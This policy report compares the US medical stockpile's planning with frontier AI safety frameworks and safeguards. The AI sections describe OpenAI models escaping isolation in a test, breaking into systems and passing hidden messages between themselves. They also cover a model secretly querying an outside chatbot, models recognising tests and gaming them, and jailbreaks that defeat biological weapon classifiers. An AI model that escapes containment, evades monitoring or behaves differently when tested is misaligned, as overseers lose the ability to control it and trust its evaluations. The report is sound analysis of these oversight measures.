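Training webinars on the stockpile's ventilators drew 1,177 participants in fiscal year 2024 but stopped after February 2025 because ASPR had no contract for more that year. ASPR nevertheless reported training 29,354 people in 2025, against a target of 1,500. Nearly nine-tenths of the reported total were YouTube views of videos about the federal medical stations, which ASPR was retiring.

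ASPR's other performance measures for the stockpile cover the accuracy of its inventory records, the condition of its goods and how reliably staff respond when recalled to duty. These can detect some kinds of decay, but they don't measure whether the stockpile is big enough or holds the right things. In January 2020, a stockpile of well-kept anthrax vaccine would have scored highly on them, even though it would not have helped against COVID-19.

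At least 15 states have thrown away some of their own pandemic supplies, according to *States trash masks and pandemic gear as huge stockpiles linger and expire*, an Associated Press investigation published by PBS. Ohio auctioned 393,000 gowns for $2,451, less than a cent each, and threw away another 7.2 million. By comparison, the entire federal stockpile held only 4.8 million gowns and coveralls when the pandemic began.

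### Handing ordinary supplies to the states

The federal stockpile now prioritises specialised products that have no ordinary market, and ASPR expects states to hold the masks, gloves and other goods that anyone can buy. After an executive order of 18 March 2025 on state and local preparedness, ASPR launched a programme that offers states advice, planning tools and help with exercises. It cites North Dakota as an example, where a small stockpile kept in a garage became a statewide reserve.

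ASPR issued general guidance in June 2025 and then consulted 614 state, local, tribal and territorial partners in two online sessions. The guidance on who should stockpile what is dated 16 December, according to a presentation by HHS, the federal health department. Two days later ASPR offered the states its retired medical stations.

The division makes some sense, because nobody but the federal government will buy smallpox vaccine, and a state can deliver masks quickly from its own warehouse. It also makes clear who should hold ordinary supplies, which nobody had settled before 2020. But the stockpile's managers used much the same argument to leave masks to the market after 2009, and the market ran out. This time the plan depends on states buying and replacing the goods, and they get no dedicated federal money for it. Ohio discarded gowns bought with federal funds, which suggests how hard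 it is to maintain such a reserve after a crisis.

In ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, the administration also proposes ending the Hospital Preparedness Program, including $240 million a year in grants, and the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of more than 260,000 volunteers. Congress may refuse, since it kept funding both for 2026 after the administration made the same proposals.

### What the closed audits show

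By January 2025 the HHS inspector general had closed all six recommendations from the audit of the stockpile's COVID-19 response. One, marked as implemented in July 2024, had asked ASPR to work to increase the stockpile's funding in line with its responsibilities. Two years later ASPR wrote that the stockpile's budget "has not kept pace" with the cost of what experts want it to hold. ASPR could meet the recommendation without getting enough money, because it was asked only to work towards an increase. The problem may therefore remain even after an agency has acted and the recommendation has been closed.

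GAO's later work on coordination is more reassuring. In 2024 GAO reported that the main guide to requesting federal supplies dated from 2014 and did not reflect that ASPR now runs the stockpile. ASPR has since required staff to review such guidance at least every two years, and in July 2025 it issued a document setting out its own role and the CDC's. GAO closed the related recommendation only after confirming in July 2026 that the document was still in use, which is a better check against decay than confirming that it exists.

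### The 2026 multiyear budget

Every year by 15 March, the law requires a five-year budget for medical countermeasures. PHEMCE, the interagency body that recommends what to stockpile, delivered its previous one in March 2024 and the next in July 2026. The new one, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), puts the total need for fiscal years 2025 to 2029 at $66.9 billion. Adding up its yearly figures for 2027 to 2029 gives these totals, in billions of dollars:

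| Recipient | Estimated need | At flat funding |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 33.2 | 5.3 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| CDC | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | **53.5** | **20.0** |

The stockpile's share rises from $750 million in 2026 to $2.05 billion in 2027 and $2.32 billion in 2029. The $750 million is what the administration had proposed for 2026, but Congress provided $1 billion, so funding would about double in 2027 rather than nearly triple.

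The flat total may also be wrong in the other direction, because it includes about $1.7 billion a year for NIH pandemic research that the budget's appendix describes as a professional judgement of what is needed. The $33.5 billion gap between the two totals is therefore only a rough guide.

The larger figures are estimates that officials made without considering competing priorities, not a formal request to Congress. The administration's actual request for 2027 is far lower. It would keep stockpile funding at $1 billion, about half of the estimated need, and give BARDA around $1.7 billion, about an eighth of its estimated need. Even funding at the higher estimate would not bring the stockpile up to all of the quantities PHEMCE recommends.

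Under the plan, anthrax and smallpox products would make up about 46% of what the stockpile buys from 2027 to 2029, compared with roughly three-quarters of its countermeasure spending from 2015 to 2021. Most of the rest would be treatments for radiation injuries, influenza and Ebola. The plan has no separate line for masks, gloves or ventilators. The $1.4 billion for "sustainment" over the three years may cover some of their upkeep, but the document does not show whether it covers replacements. That question is already urgent because respirators bought in 2020 and 2021 with a five-year life would have expired in 2025 and 2026.

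Influenza still dominates planning for specific diseases. The estimated need for influenza over the full five years is $15.7 billion, 24 times the $645 million for coronaviruses. COVID-19 has thus changed what the stockpile holds much more than which diseases officials expect next.

The largest category, at $22.5 billion, is for tools that could work against many threats, such as vaccine methods that manufacturers can quickly adapt. If funded, this category would be a good way to correct the mistake of preparing for one disease. BARDA's main budget line for such tools was $43 million in the 2026 proposal and would need to reach $4.9 billion in 2027. The administration's 2027 request drops the $10 million set aside for an unknown "Disease X".

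Prashant Yadav, a medical supply specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the budget lacks a cohesive action plan, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*. This criticism is fair, because a budget can rank its projects even though it can't also be an operational plan. The document lists dozens of things each agency will "support" and shows how flat funding would be divided among the threats. But it gives little idea of which projects officials would protect if Congress provided only a third of the money, which is much more likely than the full amount.

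### Bird flu vaccines

The case for emphasizing influenza is stronger than it was a few years ago. H5N1 bird flu reached American dairy cattle in 2024 and had infected more than 1,000 herds in 17 states by September 2025. ASPR reports 71 confirmed human infections with H5 influenza between April 2024 and February 2025, two of them fatal, and no person-to-person spread. But H5N1 also prompted the mask purchases of 2006, and other viruses caused the two pandemics since then.

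The government stockpiles bulk H5 vaccine and adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response so that each dose needs less vaccine material. American factories could make enough vaccine material for 660 million doses within six months of receiving a suitable virus. The adjuvant reserve held only enough for 162 million doses in 2025, and ASPR's target for 2027 is 100 million. Because H5 vaccines normally require two doses, 100 million doses would cover about 50 million people, or 15% of the population. That could protect health workers and many vulnerable people while manufacturers made more.

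These vaccines can both decay and be mismatched, because their ingredients expire and the virus that eventually spreads among people may differ from the one used to make them. ASPR has tried to limit the risk of mismatch by producing vaccine for the strains now circulating. In 2025 it met its target of two bulk lots, partly with emergency funds.

Delivering vaccine quickly is harder. The government aims to start distributing finished vaccine within 12 weeks of declaring an influenza pandemic. In 2009, the first doses arrived about six months after the virus appeared. The licensed methods ASPR is maintaining either grow vaccine material in eggs or cells or make it as a purified protein.

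### The cancelled mRNA projects

mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can quickly adapt to a new virus, were the most obvious way to go faster. In May 2025 the health department cancelled its support for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against pandemic influenza. That August it announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although it let some nearly finished contracts continue.

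Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against infections of the upper airways such as COVID-19 and influenza, and that a mutation can make them ineffective. He wanted to move the money to vaccines that would keep working as viruses change. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, gave a different reason, that the public no longer trusted the technology.

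Many vaccine scientists objected that COVID-19 vaccines had prevented a great many deaths even though their protection against infection faded, and that mutations weaken other vaccines too. They also considered mRNA vaccines the quickest to update.

Kennedy was right that protection against infection was short-lived, and a vaccine that lasted longer or blocked more strains would be very valuable. But this is a weak reason to abandon mRNA for pandemics, where preventing severe illness in the first months matters most. Bhattacharya's point is more relevant to preparedness, since a vaccine that people refuse is of little use. Still, people may judge the risk differently in a severe pandemic, and officials can reduce trust in the technology by criticizing it.

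The government's preferred alternatives include vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses. One influenza candidate, BPL-1357, gave nearly universal protection against a wide range of influenza viruses in non-clinical tests. It had completed its first human trial by the time of the ASPR budget, which described it as ready for mid-stage trials in early 2026. It could be an excellent vaccine, but animal results often fail to carry over to people. Funding it alongside mRNA vaccines would have been safer than giving up a method that had already worked in a pandemic.

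### Antivirals for a whole virus family

BARDA is taking a more flexible approach with a prize for new antiviral drugs. Each drug is meant to treat several viruses in the same family, so that it might also work against one that nobody has seen yet. In August 2026, BARDA named nine winners of the opening stage, who will receive $2.5 million each, and raised the total prize fund from $100 million to $150 million, according to ASPR (2026).

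Six of the winning teams are working on flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue, Zika and West Nile, and three on togaviruses, which include chikungunya. No approved broad-spectrum antiviral exists for these viruses. Researching them is sensible and makes the country less dependent on guessing right about influenza. But mosquitoes spread all four diseases named here, whereas PHEMCE's own analysis puts new respiratory diseases among the highest priorities.

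The work is also at an early stage. In the next round, teams will compete for up to $52.5 million in prizes by finding promising compounds and gathering initial evidence that they work. Even a successful drug would need years of further testing before it could enter the stockpile.

NIH is applying the same idea more widely by funding a research network that studies prototype viruses from nine families. This approach allowed researchers to use their work on MERS to develop a COVID-19 vaccine. But the budget warns that NIH's figures overstate the relevant research because the institute responsible for most of it has changed its priorities.

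### The White House pandemic office

In December 2022, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House to advise the president and coordinate the work of different departments. The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a military doctor and retired general.

After President Trump began his second term in January 2025, his administration left the office largely unstaffed. Gerald Parker, who had led the White House's biosecurity work, resigned that July. The president cannot repeal the law that created the office, but he can leave its posts empty. PHEMCE can still bring agencies together to recommend countermeasures, but it has no authority to settle disputes between departments on the president's behalf.

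## AI safeguards built for a fixed list of threats

Planners of the American stockpile name a threat, estimate the harm it would do and choose products to limit that harm. The companies that build the most capable AI models work in a similar way. Since 2023 they have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what it will do when they appear.

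### How a framework works

Under a framework, the company names a danger, such as cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make that danger serious. It then tests new models against the threshold. If a model crosses it, the company must have a specified safeguard in place before going further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for the main dangers it covers. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also reduce the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the first model to reach "Critical". With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them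 across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared AI developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve developers' policies explain how the company will update them, but only eight include conditions for halting development. The policies began as voluntary promises, but laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

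### What the three main lists cover

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which are the companies' current policies.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
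| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend | Yes | Under study, no threshold | Yes, merged with AI research |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | No | Dropped in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 |

Manipulation is the clearest disagreement. OpenAI stopped treating it as a critical risk in its 2025 revision and said it would address it through usage rules and monitoring after release, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The revision also introduced five tests for listing a danger, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Propaganda that slowly shifts opinion is hard to measure and unlikely to pass the last test.

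Five months later Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own list, after researching how AI systems manipulate people. The two companies had much the same public evidence, so they probably disagreed mostly about what a framework is for. Laws in California and the EU have since led OpenAI (2026) to include harmful manipulation in a separate compliance framework, published in May.

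Anthropic has changed its policy most often. Anthropic records these revisions since the start of 2025:

- **March 2025:** It added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split its threshold for AI research into two, one for automating entry-level work and one for dramatically speeding up progress.
- **May 2025:** It narrowed its main security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.
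- **February 2026:** It rewrote the whole policy, separating what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.
- **May 2026:** It redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, to match the threat it was worried about more closely.

The February rewrite mattered most, because it changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic had originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It now says it cannot promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone, because if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. That argument is reasonable, but the change leaves outsiders with fewer firm promises to check. Anthropic also narrowed its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons, dropping the radiological and nuclear weapons covered in 2025, and added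 misaligned AI to its list as a separate danger. Previously, the policy required a full analysis of that risk only after a model crossed a research threshold.

Google DeepMind's list of threats has mostly grown. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes the February 2025 version as covering misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. When the company added manipulation that September, it also tightened its definitions so that the strictest rules would apply to the most serious threats. In April 2026 it introduced "tracked" capability levels in some areas, alongside the existing critical levels. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this an improvement but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

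### OpenAI's rewrite

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The models left messages for each other on an internal service for distributing software packages, and reached the internet through the same service.

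OpenAI already had cyberattacks on its list of threats, but it misjudged where one might start. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on models its staff were using and on the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated it.

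The framework also did not yet specify what OpenAI would do about Critical capabilities, a gap pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had a model that might have these capabilities, and it had to work out many of the safeguards while some of its research was on hold.

On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's own, milder statement promised to "evolve" it. The company had already paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It had also begun using detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step. These are compulsory when models above a certain capability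 use tools in training or testing, and they increase the computing needed for the work they monitor by roughly 20%.

The rewrite still appears to be unfinished. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for the new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life but not a new list of thresholds. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet depend on a model's good behaviour alone. Once staff or customers are using the model, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on filters.

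This corrects July's mistake better than adding another threat to the list would, because isolation and monitoring are useful whatever a model tries to do. They were tested in a real incident on 20 September, when a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but that would have made little difference in September unless someone had also given the order sooner.

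### A novice seeking a biological weapon

A model crosses Anthropic's first weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Developers can test for this by asking experts to grade a model's answers, or by comparing how well volunteers plan parts of a task with and without the model.

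The safeguards come in layers. Classifiers, AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, check requests and answers as they appear. Slower monitoring examines them more thoroughly afterwards. Staff look for ways around the safeguards, called jailbreaks, and retrain the classifiers to block them. Vetted users, such as some researchers, can get exemptions from the classifiers. Anthropic also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any filters.

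Each layer depends on assumptions about the attacker:

| Assumption | Safeguard that depends on it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker is a novice | Classifiers trained to catch basic requests for help | An expert's narrow questions may look like ordinary research |
| The attacker mainly lacks knowledge | Refusals and classifiers, which withhold information | They prevent little if the real obstacle is materials or laboratory skill |
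| The attacker uses this company's model | All of the company's filters and monitoring | They do nothing about a rival's model or one that anyone can download |
| The attacker is an ordinary customer | Classifiers on public products | A vetted user or an employee may not face them |
| One conversation reveals the purpose | Classifiers that work in real time | Only later checks across conversations and accounts can find the pattern |

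The errors multiply, as they do in a stockpile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's classifiers stop 95% of the novices who ask its model for help. If 40% of novices use another, unfiltered model, the company stops only 57% of the total. If a quarter of the rest have accounts exempt from the classifiers, the figure drops to about 43%. Improving the classifiers to stop 99% would then add less than two percentage points. A better filter can therefore add little protection when the threat model is wrong.

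The assumption about which model the attacker uses is probably the weakest, because the company can't control that choice. Anthropic accepts this when it argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. The assumption about knowledge is harder to judge. If novices fail mostly because laboratory work is difficult, a model that only answers questions is less dangerous than it looks in a written test. In that case, checking orders for synthetic DNA would be a better use of effort, and those checks would also work whichever model the attacker used.

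Anthropic has partly addressed the first assumption through its second weapons threshold, which concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without a model's help, such a team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists to develop a new weapon. For this threat, Anthropic plans to apply its protections to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect them early. That advice would still be useful if the attackers used another company's model.

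### Acting on a forecast

Developers must decide when to act on any of these thresholds. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

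Under the policy, a company's models meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, and to find it plausible that automated research is a substantial cause. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods normally make AI development nine times more effective each year, it would become 81 times more effective (9 × 9) in a year at the doubled rate, rather than 18 times.

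Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) had estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research was the most likely cause of most of the increase. The estimate makes the forecast much easier to believe, but it doesn't prove that observed progress had met the threshold, because the policy is about capabilities overall and AI tends to be best at well-specified tasks.

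Acting on a forecast leaves more time to prepare. Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, to keeping and analysing records of all critical AI development work, and to publishing risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed. None of these can be ready in a week. British officials learned that protective gowns also needed early planning, because they took about a year to arrive.

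On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened its safeguards without waiting for proof. This gained it a few weeks, because it did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until 25 days later.

In principle, a company should act early if the chance that the forecast is right exceeds the cost of early safeguards divided by the harm of having them late. If early safeguards cost $100 million and having them late would cause $2 billion of harm, any chance above 5% is enough. The harms on these lists are so large that even doubtful forecasts can justify early action.

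Outsiders can't easily check a developer's forecast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. A company could also decide that it doesn't expect a capability, and so delay an expensive safeguard. Anthropic's filing was for investors, to whom rapid progress sounds like good news, although companies also face legal penalties for misleading statements in such filings. False alarms are another problem. A developer that often announces dangers that don't appear may find it harder to act on its next warning, much as France's mask reserve lost support after H1N1. Publishing the forecast with a date and a measurable prediction would help with both problems, because others could later see how accurate it was.

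### Training on known cases

Developers also face the problem of a fixed list when they train a model to behave well. They can give it examples of the situations they worry about, but it will encounter others after release.

Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how far such training carries over. They worked at Anthropic with older versions of its model, Claude, and measured how often a model misbehaved in a set of fictional dilemmas. They then compared different kinds of training:

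| Training material | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases similar to the test | Better scores on the test, but no improvement in separate audits |
| Advising people on their ethical dilemmas | Misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why | Less misbehaviour |
| Stories about AI systems behaving well | Less misbehaviour |

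The first result is a clear case of preparing for the wrong threat without noticing. A developer who looked only at the test would have concluded that the training had worked, but separate audits in different situations showed that the improvement was narrow.

The advice training is more encouraging because it was so unlike the test. In training, the model only advised a person who faced a dilemma, while in the test the model faced the dilemma itself and could misbehave. It therefore can't simply have memorised the right answer to a familiar scene. One plausible explanation is that giving advice makes a model practise the reasons for acting well, which apply more widely than any one example. The experiments don't prove this, though, and a score near zero on one set of fictional dilemmas is weak evidence about rare failures in real work.

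Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, has since been more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training carries over and some does not, but Lindsey's account suggests that their successes are not yet typical and that developers should keep some test situations out of training altogether.

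### Why keep a list at all?

A fixed list has advantages, and the first is that people can test a model against it. Whether a model could help a science graduate make a biological weapon is a difficult question, but evaluators can design an experiment to answer it, which they could hardly do for a question as broad as whether the model is dangerous.

Specific promises also let outsiders hold a company to account. After the Hugging Face breach, experts argued that OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). They could argue this because OpenAI had published a definition of Critical and had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It is debatable whether OpenAI fully kept that promise, since some work on Astra continued under the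 new security rules.

Precise rules help a company check its own compliance. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Its current policy is more flexible about what counts as good evidence of safety, and the company acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment.

Finally, a list directs effort to the worst harms. Safety staff and computing power are limited, and a company that tried to prepare equally for everything would probably neglect biological weapons in favour of more common but less serious problems. The same reasoning, which was sound but limited, put anthrax and smallpox at the top of the American stockpile's list.

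OpenAI requires a danger to be measurable before adding it to its list, which makes the list easier to enforce but leaves out dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. American planners had the same difficulty when buying supplies for emerging diseases. OpenAI keeps a second list of dangers to study, including models that deliberately underperform in tests or undermine their safeguards. Studying them is worthwhile, but a model can show such behaviour before researchers have agreed on a threshold for it. Until they do, protection has to come from safeguards that don't depend on naming the danger first, such as isolation, monitoring and a reliable way to stop a model.

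## AI safeguards that weaken after they are built

Isolation and monitoring can work against threats nobody has identified, but like all AI safeguards, they need upkeep. A filter that blocked nearly every attack in testing may block far fewer a year later if nobody updates it, because developers release stronger models and attackers learn new methods.

### How a safeguard loses force

One cause is that models outgrow the assessments and defences designed for earlier ones. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that neither the report nor the review applied to Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had. Containment can also fall behind. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI's July breach showed that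 isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Those environments may always have had flaws that less capable models had not found.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once models score near the maximum, a test can't measure further improvement, and Anthropic's clearest evaluations have reached that point, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For the February report, the company relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR warned that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

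A test can also fail because the model recognises it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The Next Web reported that some of Anthropic's tests had also leaked into its training data. There is good evidence that models recognise tests, but nobody knows how much bad behaviour this hides. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

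Attackers change their methods too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations in seven areas, including cyberattacks and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report can cover only the misuse that Anthropic noticed. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, which suggests the old ones had gaps.

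Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, compares an automated attack system with people competing for cash rewards to get past the company's biological weapons classifiers. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the competitions had run for weeks or months. If attackers build similar systems, estimates based on how long people need to break a safeguard will be far too optimistic. Anthropic says in the roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

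A company's filters also prevent less harm as open-weight models improve, because anyone can download and run those models instead. This reasoning is sound, but there is little direct evidence of how many attackers do this, partly because no company can watch what people do with a model on their own computers.

There is also little evidence that staff and budgets move away from safeguards after they are built, and most of it comes from Anthropic's own disclosures. The company used to check a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution. It stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed, and a recent repeat again found nothing. It also moved the first deadline of an ambitious security project from May to September 2026 to work on more urgent security improvements. Both decisions look reasonable, and neither shows that a safeguard got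 weaker. Resources can also move towards safety, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that this happened at OpenAI after the July breach. It is too early to know whether that attention will last longer than governments' interest in masks did after 2009.

Some safeguards that seem to have weakened over time were faulty from the start. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed the problem.

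Anthropic later used another of its models to search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high-risk, but all except 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic has since corrected the risk rating in its February report from "very low" to "low". The classifiers had not decayed, but a routine inspection would have caught the fault, because a single test request sent through a contractor's account would not have been blocked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections.

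### A safety case that has to be maintained

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The assistant's protections include refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans.

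The developer first turns the strength of these protections into an amount of time:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain useful answers. The developer records how long each member takes and adds time for the accounts they would have lost to bans.
3. Experts estimate a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work, both with an unprotected assistant and with no assistant.

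The model then treats safeguards as a delay. If a novice needs time *w* to do some work with an unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add time *e*, then:

chance of success after *w* + *e* with safeguards = chance after *w* without them

The yearly risk is the number of attempts, multiplied by the average chance of success and the damage each success would do. The chance is averaged because some novices give up sooner than others. The assistant's "uplift" is the extra risk it creates, which is this total minus the risk that would exist without it. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold set in advance.

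In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 novices a year each spend 12 months on an attempt. The red team needs three hours of evasion for every hour of useful work, so a novice gets only three months of useful help in 12 months. Then somebody publishes a jailbreak that cuts the evasion time to 20 minutes per hour of useful work.

| Situation | Months of assisted work | Chance of success | Expected attacks a year |
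|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 12 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Safeguards as tested | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Safeguards after the new jailbreak | 9 | 0.3% | 0.3 |

The uplift rises from 0.05 extra attacks a year to 0.25, or from one every 20 years to one every four. The developer has not changed the model or the filters, and the original test was accurate when the red team ran it.

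Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the test running after release. The red team keeps looking for weaknesses for months and searches social media and black markets for other people's jailbreaks. The developer pays rewards for reported jailbreaks and retrains its classifiers every 24 hours. It must act before risk exceeds the threshold. Once the results predict that this will happen, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

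Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary, but they tested whether it could be long enough by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. If a later model let novices work three times as fast, the three months might shrink to about one, leaving the developer no time to spare. The researchers accept that their method doesn't suit threats that can cause large-scale harm within days.

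Other parts of the argument can go out of date. The safety case assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use, partly because language models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Nine months later, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were recognising tests more often. A developer relying on the assumption would need fresh evidence, although this finding doesn't disprove it.

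Open-weight models create a further problem because the uplift calculation compares the assistant with whatever else is available. If a downloadable model raised the chance of success without the assistant to 0.2%, the expected number of attacks would be at least 0.2 a year. The company's assistant with its original safeguards would then appear to add no risk, even though attacks had become twice as likely. The calculation would correctly measure the company's contribution but could falsely reassure a government.

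Clymer and colleagues call a safety case "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification" because attack methods, AI capabilities and the benefits of keeping a model available all change. Steps that don't involve AI may also get easier. They describe their calculation as a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs, and warn that overly cautious estimates could produce false alarms. The absolute numbers are the weakest part of the calculation. Repeating the same test is more informative, because a large fall in evasion time is a warning even if nobody knows exactly how many would-be attackers there are.

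### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling of the pace of progress is an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy.

METR read a private version of the report and examined other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold, and concluded that the public report understated the evidence of acceleration.

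Part of the problem was the age of the August report. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary, says that METR's main measure, an index of benchmark scores, rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by 29 points a year since. At the faster rate, Anthropic's models would have gained about nine points in the 16 weeks between 15 July and METR's review. The two strongest models in the August report were only about 1.5 points apart on the company's index. A report on models can therefore become outdated faster than a national inventory of masks.

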